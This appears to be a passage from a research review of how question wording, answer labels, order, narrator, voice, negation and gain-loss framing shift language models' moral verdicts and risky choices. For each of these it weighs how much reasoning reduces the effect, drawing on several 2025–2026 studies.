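Reasoning moved the apparent bias towards zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. Huang calculated these changes only from questions with usable answers at both settings, so they can differ slightly from the gaps in the table. All three changes are far too large to be due to chance. Haiku typically wrote the longest reasoning of the three models but was left with the largest bias.

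The bias that remains in Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning may be towards the negative verdict rather than the word "no". Without reasoning, real yes/no words pulled the model's answers more strongly than arbitrary labels did, by 0.38, but with reasoning this difference disappeared. Its preference for "B" over "A" also fell, from 0.40 to about 0.05. With reasoning on, however, it leaned towards the negative verdict by 0.08 to 0.15, whether it answered in letters, numerals or signs. Someone who neither fully approves of an act nor fully opposes it would answer the same way, so part of the remaining bias may be a defensible response to a close dilemma.

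Reasoning also made some models' numerical ratings more consistent. Across the 24 versions of the rating question, the typical variation in a dilemma's stance fell from 0.20 to 0.11 in Haiku, from 0.14 to 0.10 in Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.15 to 0.10 in GPT-5.5 at high effort. The other models showed no clear change.

### Sonnet 4.6 keeps its word pull

At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's position pull shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, while its word pull barely changed. Huang concludes that reasoning corrected the position pull but not the word pull.

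The evidence that the word pull persists with reasoning is fairly good. At maximum effort, the model often put its answer in bold with a full stop, a format that the study's main parser rejected, so only 31% of the planned sets of four answers were complete. A more lenient parser recovered almost all of the missing answers. With these included, the word pull was −0.11, still not clearly different from the −0.15 without reasoning.

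It is less certain that reasoning removed the position pull. Huang collected the maximum-effort answers about two weeks after the others, and with thinking off, a related measure of the order effect in this model had shrunk by 0.09 over seven weeks. Drift could therefore account for much of the change, which was 0.11 or 0.13 depending on the parser. The run with the 8,000-token budget was in the same week as the run with thinking off and had a position pull of −0.06, so about half of the improvement appeared with only seven tokens of reasoning.

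### Changes that the apparent bias hides

GPT-5.6 Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every setting, but its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. An evaluator who compared only "approve" with "oppose" would have missed this improvement.

Luna's attachment also roughly halved between no reasoning and high effort when the labels were numerals, plus and minus signs, or the Chinese words for "yes" and "no". With the fifth pair of labels, "I do" and "I do not", it rose from +0.20 to +0.29. The alternative questions that ask about the opposite action had already removed most of Luna's attachment, but Huang tested them only with reasoning off, so the experiment cannot show whether reasoning would help with questions worded that way.

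Luna's flat apparent bias is also weak evidence that reasoning doesn't affect that bias, because Luna reasoned much less often on the plain yes/no questions than on the questions it answered in letters. At high effort, it wrote no reasoning for 62.4% of the yes/no questions and 20.5% of the lettered ones. At low effort, the figures were 88.8% and 56.6%.

GPT-5.4 mini looked unbiased without reasoning, then leaned towards "yes" by 0.19 at low effort and 0.11 at high effort. Both changes are larger than chance would easily produce, but the bias at high effort is not clearly different from the bias without reasoning. Huang presents this as a case where more reasoning does not steadily reduce bias. The results with the Chinese words suggest how this could happen, because that test separates a preference for the word from a preference for the verdict.

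| Effort | Apparent bias, English | Pull of the Chinese words | Verdict attachment, Chinese | Sum of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.01 | −0.28 | +0.21 | −0.07 |
| Low | +0.19 | −0.03 | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| High | +0.11 | 0.00 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

Without reasoning, a bias towards the word for "no" roughly cancelled a preference for affirming. A little reasoning removed the word bias, which made the preference for affirming visible, and more reasoning then weakened that preference too. If the English words work the same way, reasoning made GPT-5.4 mini look more biased by removing one of two biases that had offset each other. Lee and colleagues saw something similar when step-by-step prompts reduced double "no" answers but increased double "yes" answers.

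### Susceptibility and decisiveness

To tell real robustness from decisiveness that merely hides a bias, Huang fitted a curve to each model's answers across the dilemmas:

p₊ = σ((θ + m) / s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m) / s)

As before, p₊ is the endorsement rate when "yes" endorses the act, p₋ is the rate when "no" does, and θ is the stance from the model's ratings. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability, so 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 3 becomes 95%.

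m is the model's susceptibility, or how far the wording shifts its stance. It is positive for a pull towards "yes" and negative for one towards "no". s describes decisiveness. When s is small, even a slight leaning produces a nearly unanimous verdict. Huang fitted the position pull separately in the same way.

Suppose m is 0.2, so the wording shifts the stance by 0.2 in either direction. The table shows the resulting bias for dilemmas at different distances from a tie, first for a moderately decisive model and then for a very decisive one.

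| Stance θ | s | Endorses when that means "yes" | Endorses when that means "no" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a tie) | 0.2 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |
| 0 (a tie) | 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 96 points |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

When s is 0.2, the same susceptibility produces a bias of 46 points on a tied dilemma and only 4 points on a clear one. A study that used only clear dilemmas would find almost no bias in this model.

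Greater decisiveness removes the bias from moderately close dilemmas but makes it worse on tied ones. If the dilemmas are spread evenly between −1 and +1, these effects cancel. The two curves are identical but shifted 2m apart, so the area between them is 2m. Dividing by the range's width of 2 gives an average bias of about m, or 20 points here, whatever the value of s. Decisiveness therefore makes the average bias understate susceptibility mainly when a study has few dilemmas that the model finds nearly tied. In Huang's results, m and the average bias ranked the 23 configurations almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

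We can use the fit to estimate how reasoning affects the bias on an exact tie, where the wording matters most. The bias there is 2σ(m/s) − 1. The last column of the next table shows this value, calculated from Huang's published estimates for the word pull.

| Model | Susceptibility m | s | Implied bias on a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.42 → −0.17 | 0.38 → 0.14 | −0.50 → −0.54 |
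| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.88 → −0.12 | 0.39 → 0.17 | −0.81 → −0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.11 → −0.13 | 0.20 → 0.14 | −0.27 → −0.43 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.23 → −0.02 | 0.22 → 0.03 | −0.48 → −0.34 |

Reasoning cut Haiku's susceptibility by 59%, but s fell by about as much. The word therefore affected Haiku's answers in a smaller range of dilemmas, but its effect on a truly tied dilemma was as large as before. On an evenly balanced moral question, turning reasoning on would give little protection from the yes-no effect. It would give some protection from the order effect, since Haiku's implied position bias on a tie halved, from −0.43 to −0.22.

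These figures are rough. All four fits with reasoning on include many answers near 0% or 100%, which makes m and s hard to estimate. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, Huang trusts only the direction of the effect. The estimates also depend on the assumption that the wording shifts every dilemma by the same amount. Huang used the fit to predict the results for Haiku with thinking off on the ten new dilemmas, before decoding its yes/no answers to them. Both average pulls came within 0.06 of the prediction, but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.39. For the position pull, reusing the average from the original dilemmas would have worked better than the fit.

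Decisiveness is also different from the temperature setting. Huang ran every model at a temperature of 1, yet s ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. For two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Nemotron 3 Nano, Huang could confirm from the probabilities of the answer tokens that the models sampled their answers at a temperature close to 1. Thinking still cut s roughly in half, from 0.27 to 0.15 in Qwen and from 0.30 to 0.13 in Nemotron. It reduced Qwen's inconsistency between versions of a question but increased Nemotron's yes-no bias.

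More decisive verdicts can look like a change of moral view. Maximum reasoning raised Opus 5's average yes/no stance by 0.32 towards the option that does more good but breaks a rule, while its ratings stayed the same. The ratings already leaned towards that option on 13 of the 18 dilemmas, often only slightly, so turning slight leanings into near-unanimous verdicts would raise the average by itself. In the three GPT models, high effort also moved the ratings in the same direction, by 0.10 to 0.19. This gives some support to Pfeffer and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning makes OpenAI's models more utilitarian. None of the Claude models that reasoned showed a clear shift in ratings.

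### Three explanations for a bias near zero

Huang uses the fit to interpret three configurations that look almost unbiased on the ordinary test. A dilemma counts as near the tie if its wording can still change the verdict.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | Dilemmas near the tie | s | Huang's interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | +0.01 | 17 of 18 | 0.30 | Robust |
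| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.03 | 3 of 18 | 0.05 | Decisiveness hides susceptibility |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | 7 of 18 | 0.03 | Unresolved |

GPT-5.4 mini had the most opportunity to show a bias and showed none, with an estimated m of −0.03 and an interval from −0.12 to +0.09. Huang calls this genuine robustness in the main text but, more carefully, an unusually informative failure to detect an effect in the supplement. "Robust" may be too generous, since the results with Chinese labels suggest that two opposite biases cancelled out in this model.

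Gemini 3 Flash was so decisive that the wording could rarely change its verdict. On an exact tie, its fits imply a pull of about −0.53 towards "no" and a smaller one of about +0.18 towards the first option. Huang ran Gemini only with high reasoning, so the results cannot show whether reasoning made it so decisive.

Opus 5 could belong with either of them. Its estimated m is −0.02, but its verdicts follow its ratings so sharply that the wording could matter only on dilemmas extremely close to a tie. The interval for m/s runs from −3.53 to +0.15. On a tied dilemma, the bias could therefore be anywhere from −0.94, where the answer word almost entirely determines the verdict, to +0.07, where it hardly matters. Narrowing this range would require new dilemmas that Opus rates as almost perfectly balanced.

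### Newer models and related tests

Huang collected the answers between June and August 2026 from the Claude 4.5, 4.6 and 5 generations, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6, and Gemini 3 and 3.1. No one appears to have repeated the full experiment on later models, and the differences between the ten models are little help in predicting how their successors would behave.

The closest comparison comes from Won and colleagues, who counted the dilemmas on which a model was locked to one answer letter. Besides the Claude models, they tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was locked on all 18 dilemmas when they ran it through a program that restricted its output. When they used a direct connection and the model could reason, it was locked on four, fewer than chance would produce. The drop is much larger than any they found in the Claude models, but the two runs differed in the program used as well as in reasoning.

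Their results also suggest that a model's letter bias can shrink without its verdicts becoming more decisive. They scored how one-sided a model's choices were from 0 (an even split) to 1 (the same choice every time). With a direct connection, turning reasoning on reduced the number of locked dilemmas for both Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, but Opus's one-sidedness score barely changed, from 0.66 to 0.64, and Sonnet's fell from 0.79 to 0.67.

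*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) compared medium and high reasoning effort on ten topics. Results were nearly identical, and the question's framing and polarity remained the main influences on the answers. Both settings involved reasoning, so the comparison shows only that asking for more reasoning made no systematic difference.

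## Paraphrase, active and passive voice, and narrator

Huang varied the question and the answer format but kept the text of each dilemma fixed. Other researchers rewrite the dilemma itself. In the largest such study, van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 129,156 judgments from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B on their set of 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole. The allowed verdicts were that the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was to blame, or that more information was needed.

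### Eleven edits to a Reddit post

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edited every post in eleven ways. Surface edits change a detail that should not affect the verdict. Point-of-view edits retell the story without Reddit's vocabulary. Persuasion cues add a sentence for or against the narrator.

| Family | Edit | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Surface | Add an irrelevant sentence | 8.1% |
| Surface | Remove a background sentence | 7.9% |
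| Surface | Change a trivial detail, such as the time of day | 6.9% |
| Point of view | Retell in the third person | 27.3% |
| Point of view | Retell in the first person, without Reddit terms | 21.3% |
| Persuasion | The narrator admits to a pattern of such behaviour | 12.1% |
| Persuasion | Friends say the narrator was wrong | 11.6% |
| Persuasion | The narrator denies doing anything wrong | 11.0% |
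| Persuasion | The other person has done this before | 10.6% |
| Persuasion | The narrator expresses guilt | 10.5% |
| Persuasion | Friends say the narrator was right | 9.1% |

The 7.5% average for surface edits was mostly within the noise floor, but some of these edits may have mattered morally. One removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image.

Persuasion cues flipped 10.8%. Several add evidence as well as rhetoric, since a habit of behaving badly is a reason for blame.

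Point-of-view edits flipped 24.3% of verdicts, ranging from 17.2% for GPT-4.1 to 30.2% for Qwen2.5, well above each model's noise floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also report that 37.9% of dilemmas kept their verdicts under the surface edits but flipped when the point of view changed. That figure probably counts a dilemma if any one of its verdicts changed. Four models each judged two rewrites, so each dilemma had eight chances to flip.

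### A new narrator or new answer labels?

One of the two point-of-view edits kept the original posts in the first person. It only removed the Reddit terms and replaced "Am I the asshole?" with a question such as "Am I at fault?". It still flipped 21.3% of verdicts, just 6 percentage points fewer than the third-person version.

The answer labels changed too. The prompt for the original posts named the forum and offered Reddit's own labels, such as "NTA" for "Not the Asshole". The prompt for the retold stories did not name the forum and offered labels such as "Not_At_Fault" or "Others_At_Fault". Oh and Demberg had already found that changing the labels alone can reverse a model's choice. The 24.3% therefore combines the effects of the narrator, the forum's vocabulary and the labels, and the narrator may account for only a small part of it.

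A cleaner test would also use the neutral labels for the original posts. Another option is to drop the labels and compare free-text answers, as *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) does. It uses a second model to check whether the answers to the first-person and third-person versions find fault with the same act, ignoring differences in tone.

The third-person version can also hide people's gender, as when "he" becomes "their partner" in the post about the gaming chair. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) found that four models blamed the poster less when the poster was a woman, and more when the other party was a woman. If a verdict flips because the rewrite hides someone's gender, the original verdict was at fault for depending on it.

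The point-of-view edits reduced verdicts against the narrator and verdicts against the other party, and increased verdicts that blamed everyone or no one. Distrust of first-person accounts cannot be the whole explanation, because in that case the third-person version should mainly have cleared narrators of blame. However, the new labels make the pattern hard to interpret.

Other studies suggest models may side with whoever is speaking. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models adopted the narrator's reading of an ambiguous social situation in 13 of 36 first-person prompts and 7 of 36 third-person ones, a gap that could be due to chance. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick distributed blame substantially differently depending on whether they were told to imagine being the narrator or the narrator's opponent.

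*ABHBench* (2026) casts the model as an android that must decide whether to shoot. Retelling the scene in the third person changed the models' decisions, but the direction of the change depended on the model. The new narrator also changes the question from what the model would do to what someone else should do, so different answers need not be inconsistent.

### Changing only the instructions

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested different instructions on 100 unedited posts. The standard prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation. The table shows how often each alternative prompt changed the verdict, averaged over the four models.

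| Change to the instructions | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|
| Explain first, then give the verdict | 22.8% |
| Move the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task | 22.5% |
| Remove the instructions and send only the post | 55.0% |

They conclude that such choices matter more than any edit to the story, but the two sets of flip rates are not directly comparable because the smaller sample had a larger share of fragile cases. The researchers chose that sample so that each of the four main verdicts appeared equally often. In the full collection, 55.6% of verdicts blamed the other party, which was the most stable verdict.

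Another weakness of the 55.0% figure is that models given no instructions wrote free-form advice, which another model had to sort into the five categories. On a validation set of 59 responses, this classifier matched one human rater 47.5% of the time and the other 55.9%.

The explanation-first prompt is a small test of explicit reasoning, since the model writes a paragraph before its verdict. It changed many verdicts and made models slightly less likely to blame one side alone (67.2% of verdicts, down from 71.0%). But van Nuenen and Sachdeva do not report whether explanation-first verdicts changed less often when the story was edited.

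### The check on reasoning models

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then tested four reasoning models on 1,200 texts (100 original posts and 100 examples of each edit). Each model judged every text in three setups: verdict first, explanation first, and instructions in the system prompt. The overall flip rate was 19.4%, and the models' individual rates ranged from 17.2% for o3-mini to 22.9% for QwQ-32B.

The next table compares each reasoning model with an ordinary model from the same company. It shows the percentage of texts that received the same verdict under all three sets of instructions.

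| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Same verdict all three times | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → the same model with extended thinking | 67.8 → 69.2 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 → DeepSeek R1 | 58.6 → 61.3 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B → QwQ-32B | 59.6 → 64.0 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4.1 → o3-mini | 58.9 → 78.4 | 19.5 |

Only the Claude comparison uses the same model with and without reasoning. DeepSeek R1 is a reasoning-trained variant of V3, and the models in the last two pairs differ in size or design. The closest comparisons show almost no benefit from reasoning, although it appears to make verdicts much more stable in the OpenAI models.

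The gains for Claude and DeepSeek could be due to chance. If we treat the texts as independent, the 95% intervals run from about −2 to +5 points for Claude and about −1 to +7 for DeepSeek. A gain as large as o3-mini's is therefore very unlikely for either model, but a modest one is possible. DeepSeek R1 also failed to give a usable answer to 9.5% of the explanation-first prompts, which adds some uncertainty. The study gives no noise floor for the reasoning models, so part of their remaining disagreement may be random.

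This check compares different instructions for the same text, so it cannot show whether reasoning makes a verdict less sensitive to a change of narrator. The researchers drew the texts separately for each kind of edit, so few of the rewritten posts would have had their originals in the sample.

The models' written reasoning gives some idea of why the gains were small. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified about 9,800 reasoning traces from Claude, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B. In 58.3% of them, the model took a side within the first third of its analysis, before properly considering both parties.

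Claude seriously tested its own view in 50.0% of its traces, compared with 21.5% for DeepSeek R1 and 14.0% for QwQ-32B. But thinking raised Claude's consistency by only 1.4 points. Verdicts were less stable on the cases that models rechecked most. A difficult case could easily lead to both more rechecking and less stable verdicts, so this doesn't show that rechecking causes instability.

### Paraphrasing the whole scenario

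Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's surface edits changed only a small part of each post, so their low flip rate is weak evidence of how verdicts respond to a complete paraphrase. Madur's ten paraphrase pairs were too few for a firm conclusion. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, wrote five full paraphrases of three dilemmas in which the model acts as an agent. In one, a monitoring system detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review before intervening.

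They also varied the stakes over five levels, for example from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. For each paraphrase at each level, they sampled every model 100 times and recorded how often it took a particular action. At a single level, the rates for different paraphrases differed by as much as 99 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 97 for GPT-5.4. Eight of the nine models had a gap of more than 50 points on at least one level.

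These are worst cases, since each model had 15 chances to produce a large gap, but random sampling is not a plausible explanation for them. Even if a model took the action half the time under every paraphrase, sampling alone would produce a largest gap of only about 20 points.

The effect depended heavily on the dilemma. On the chemical leak dilemma, four models scored at least 0.98 out of 1 on a combined measure that includes stability across paraphrases. The same four scored between 0.21 and 0.36 on a dilemma about whether to answer a customer's privacy question directly. Libert and colleagues did not compare reasoning with no reasoning, so their results show how much a paraphrase can matter but not whether reasoning would help.

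### Active and passive voice

No published experiment appears to have compared active-voice and passive-voice versions of the same moral dilemma with reasoning on and off. The evidence on voice comes from related tasks.

The type of passive matters because some versions, such as "The leader is killed", leave out the killer. A model that assigns less blame after reading such a version may do so simply because it has less information.

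*Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) tested both kinds, along with a version with wording such as "getting filled". Four models predicted which of three candidates an employer would prefer and, in a separate task, whether someone who had seen a car break-in would go to the police.

| Wording | Chose the least favoured candidate | Predicted a visit to the police |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 2.0% | 76.8% |
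| Passive, naming who acts | 4.5% | 80.6% |
| Passive, not naming who acts | 1.4% | 75.8% |
| Passive with "getting" | 0.0% | 77.5% |

The differences are small. With 352 responses per wording in the hiring task, even the rise from 2.0% to 4.5% could be due to chance. But the averages can hide larger effects in single models. Basu and Chakraborty report that passive wording lowered GPT-3.5's police predictions by 13.2 points. In both tasks, the models predict what people would typically do rather than give a moral verdict, and the hiring task has no wrongdoer whose responsibility the passive could obscure.

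Blandfort and colleagues come closer to testing a moral verdict, because they measured how often four models chose to save the young over the old. They kept the dilemma's wording the same and reworded their user-preference cue in ten ways, including the passive voice, typing errors and capital letters. For each model, the table shows the direction of the cue in which the passive had its most unusual effect.

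| Model | Group the user prefers | Saved the young, original wording | Passive | Range for the other nine rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Young | 89.6% | 78.9% | 81.8–93.6% |
| Grok 4.1 | Old | 91.4% | 72.6% | 83.4–94.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Old | 44.6% | 54.5% | 35.2–48.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Old | 26.6% | 0.1% | 7.5–28.7% |

The overall pattern survives rewording, as Blandfort and colleagues say, but they describe the differences between wordings as a few percentage points. In these cases the passive moved the choice by 10 to 27 points, more than any other rewording. It made the user's preference for the old more persuasive to Grok and Llama and less persuasive to DeepSeek. A personal preference sounds odd in the passive, so the models may have reacted more to the sentence's formality or emphasis than to its grammar. This test did not compare reasoning with no reasoning either.

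### Negation with and without reasoning

The closest test of sentence structure that does vary reasoning is about negation. In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) asked models whether they agreed with a decision in each of 14 ethical dilemmas. They worded each decision in four ways, including "They should" and "They should not". Their fragility score is the difference between a model's highest and lowest rates of endorsing the action across the four wordings.

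The table gives this gap in percentage points for two model families, averaged over two dilemmas in each field. Each arrow points from the version without reasoning to the version with it.

| Field | Grok 4.1 Fast | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 100 → 62 | 38 → 47 |
| Medicine | 10 → 12 | 25 → 12 |
| Education | 50 → 0 | 43 → 43 |
| Business | 77 → 23 | 42 → 42 |
| Science | 50 → 2 | 60 → 27 |
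| War | 0 → 57 | 58 → 15 |
| Law | 50 → 5 | 5 → 40 |
| Average | 48 → 23 | 39 → 32 |

Reasoning halved Grok's average gap, but it went from perfectly consistent to highly inconsistent on the war dilemmas. Kimi became more consistent on war but much less consistent on law. Elkins and Chun caution that the paired versions may differ in more than reasoning.

Part of the improvement may come from more decisive answers. A model that endorsed an action half the time under every wording would still show an average gap of about 19 points, because each rate comes from only 30 answers. If reasoning made that model choose the same action every time, the gap would fall to zero even though the wording had never affected its answers.

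Someone who thinks an act is optional could disagree with both "They should" and "They should not", so these wordings, like "approve" and "oppose", are not perfect opposites. Elkins and Chun leave passive voice to future work.

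## Gain and loss wording in risky choices

Elkins and Chun's wordings differed by a "not", which a careful reader can allow for, but gain-loss framing doesn't require a negation. In the best-known example, from 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people.

| Wording | Programme A | Programme B |
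|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved | A 1/3 chance that 600 people will be saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody will |
| Loss | 400 people will die | A 1/3 chance that nobody will die and a 2/3 chance that 600 people will |

Programme B saves 600 people a third of the time, or 200 on average, so both programmes have the same expected number of deaths. Someone could choose A because they dislike gambling with lives, or B because they want everyone to have a chance. Neither is a reason to switch when only the wording changes, but many people do. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* reports the original result, in which 72% of people chose the certain option under gain wording and 22% under loss wording. The effect also appears in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people, where loss wording moved the average preference about one point towards the gamble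 on a six-point scale.

The two wordings may not be equivalent. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (Payne, 2025) cites experiments by the psychologist David Mandel in which the effect largely disappeared once the analysis allowed for how people interpret the numbers. A reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" to mean at least 400. Programme A would then be better under the first wording than under the second, so it would make sense to switch programmes when the wording changes.

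### Six models answering directly

In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand tested the effect in models that answer without reasoning. They wrote a version of the disease problem and three problems with the same structure, about a $600,000 reserve fund, 600 units of city equipment and 600 hectares of forest. They worded each problem once in terms of gains and once in terms of losses, and the models had to reply with a single letter. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its thinking turned off.

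Before choosing, a model could sometimes read up to four of seven information cards on topics such as cost, timing and the worst case. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option without cards, and the gap between the two wordings with and without cards. The gaps are in percentage points and come from unrounded figures.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to two cards | Gap, up to four cards |
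|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, every model gambled much more under loss wording than under gain wording, as people do. Rewording the problems without changing the gain or loss description shifted this gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

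The cards reduced most of the gaps, but most cards also gave reasons against the gamble, so a model that had been gambling under loss wording might have switched to the safe option because of those reasons. The cards also described outcomes in both gain and loss terms. And a model with cards answered in two steps, first choosing what to read, while a model without them answered at once. Chandramouli and Gernand acknowledge all three problems.

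With cards, almost all the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the sentence about 400 people dying. GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in 73% of those cases and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other version. For these two models, the extra information nearly removed the effect of wording on choices about money, equipment and forest, but not on choices about lives. The mention of death may have caused this difference, or the models may have recognised a textbook problem and repeated the usual human answer.

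Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because earlier work had found them largely insensitive to gain-loss framing, but that work studied a different kind of problem.

### Reasoning models and money gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models and 360 people three choices between gambles for money. The best-known models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers class as reasoning models, mostly chose the option with the higher expected payoff. Their choices correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of an ideal payoff maximiser. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

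The order of the gambles hardly affected the reasoning models but strongly affected the conversational ones. This is relevant to moral verdicts because swapping two options is the same kind of change whether the choice concerns money or lives. Ge and colleagues also report that reasoning models were insensitive to gain-loss framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it.

These comparisons are between different models, so the researchers also looked at related versions of open models. From each model's choices, they estimated its decisiveness on a scale from about 0, where the model chooses at random, to 1,000, where it almost always picks the option it values more. The next table gives the results for gambles involving losses.

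| Conversational version | Reasoning version | Decisiveness about losses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.01 → 403 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.01 → 1,000 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Olmo-3-7B-Think | 121 → 1,000 |

Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key difference between the two groups. But the paired models may also differ in whether they write out a calculation before choosing. The Olmo pair suggests that earlier training in reasoning is not enough. Its conversational version started from a checkpoint that had already learned from reasoning examples, but after further training it behaved like the other conversational models.

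Asking for a one-sentence explanation brought most conversational models closer to the payoff-maximising choice, while asking for a mathematical explanation often helped less. The experiment did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, so it provides little evidence about the effect of reasoning first.

### Reversed payoffs

The paper's appendix lists the three pairs of gambles. To turn a gain into a loss, the researchers added the word "Lose".

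| Option A | Option B | Expected payoff of A | Expected payoff of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 | 34% chance of $96 | $33.00 | $32.64 |
| 80% chance of $5,000 | $3,500 for certain | $4,000 | $3,500 |
| 10% chance of $7 | 20% chance of $4 | $0.70 | $0.80 |

In the disease problem, the same number of people live under either wording. Here, the chooser gains $3,500 in one version and loses $3,500 in the other, so a payoff maximiser should choose differently in each. In the second pair, it should take the 80% chance of winning $5,000, but accept a certain loss of $3,500 over an 80% chance of losing $5,000.

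The researchers' measure of consistency reflects this reversal:

frame consistency = 1 − the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

p(gain) is how often the model chooses a given option when the amounts are gains, and p(loss) is how often it chooses that option when they are losses. A model scores 1 if its preference reverses completely. The next table applies the formula to the second pair for four hypothetical choosers.

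| Chooser | When winning | When losing | Frame consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected payoff | Gambles | Takes the certain loss | 1 |
| Plays safe with gains, gambles with losses | Takes the certain gain | Gambles | 1 |
| Picks at random | Gambles half the time | Gambles half the time | 1 |
| Always plays safe | Takes the certain gain | Takes the certain loss | 0 |

The chooser in the second row behaves as most people do in the disease problem and gets a perfect score. A chooser who always avoids risk scores zero, although that preference is coherent. The measure therefore cannot detect the bias that Tversky and Kahneman found. This may also help explain why framing seemed to influence people much less than it influenced conversational models, a result that surprised Ge and colleagues.

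The reasoning models closely matched the ideal payoff maximiser, so they probably got their high scores by calculating. This ability does not show that they would choose the same programme when told that 200 people "will be saved" as when told that 400 "will die".

Other evidence links reasoning to calculation. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) found that models with thinking enabled followed the basic axioms of rational choice more closely, such as not preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. With thinking on, the small model Qwen3-4B switched from a certain sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value exceeded that sum.

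The model lost this precision when Tak and colleagues told it to adopt a state of fear. It then almost never gambled, however good the odds. In their illustration, the model calculates that the gamble is better, then declines it because the user wants it to show fear. A model that does this may be following an instruction rather than showing a bias, but its calculation no longer determines its choice.

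### When the sums come out equal

The options in the disease problem have equal expected value. Payne tested models on scenarios with this feature, including a border dispute, a business merger and the last two minutes of a championship game. Each scenario offered a safe, a moderate and a bold option. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which ran with thinking on and off.

Payne scored the options 0, 1 and 2 for risk and subtracted the average score under gain wording from the average score under loss wording. A positive number in the table means the model took more risk under loss wording.

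| Scenario | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking off | Claude Sonnet 4, thinking on | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | +1.80 | +1.68 | +1.64 |
| Border dispute | +0.64 | +0.56 | +0.27 |
| Border dispute, in French | +0.40 | +0.45 | +0.13 |
| Maritime crisis | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.28 |
| Trade route | +0.08 | +0.08 | +0.08 |
| Business merger | +0.08 | −0.24 | +0.08 |
| Career change | −0.56 | −0.60 | −0.48 |

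Claude's average absolute shift was 0.57 with thinking either off or on. However, the prompt asked every model for a rationale with its decision, and the rationale comes first in the printed answers from models without thinking. Claude may therefore have reasoned in both conditions, in which case the comparison shows only that additional thinking made no difference.

The two versions of each scenario also describe different situations. In the gain version of the championship game, the score is tied. The safe option guarantees a half-point lead, which is all the team needs, while the bold option gains nothing three times out of four. In the loss version, the team is 15 points behind, so a guaranteed half-point is useless. A good coach would take more risk when losing, so the shift in this scenario, the largest in the table, is not good evidence of bias.

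The models' written rationales are more informative than the size of the shifts. In the military scenarios, o3 calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time. Having found them equal, it had to choose on other grounds, and it used details of the story. In one answer it chose a show of force, partly to keep its deterrent credible, and in another it negotiated because that guaranteed some progress.

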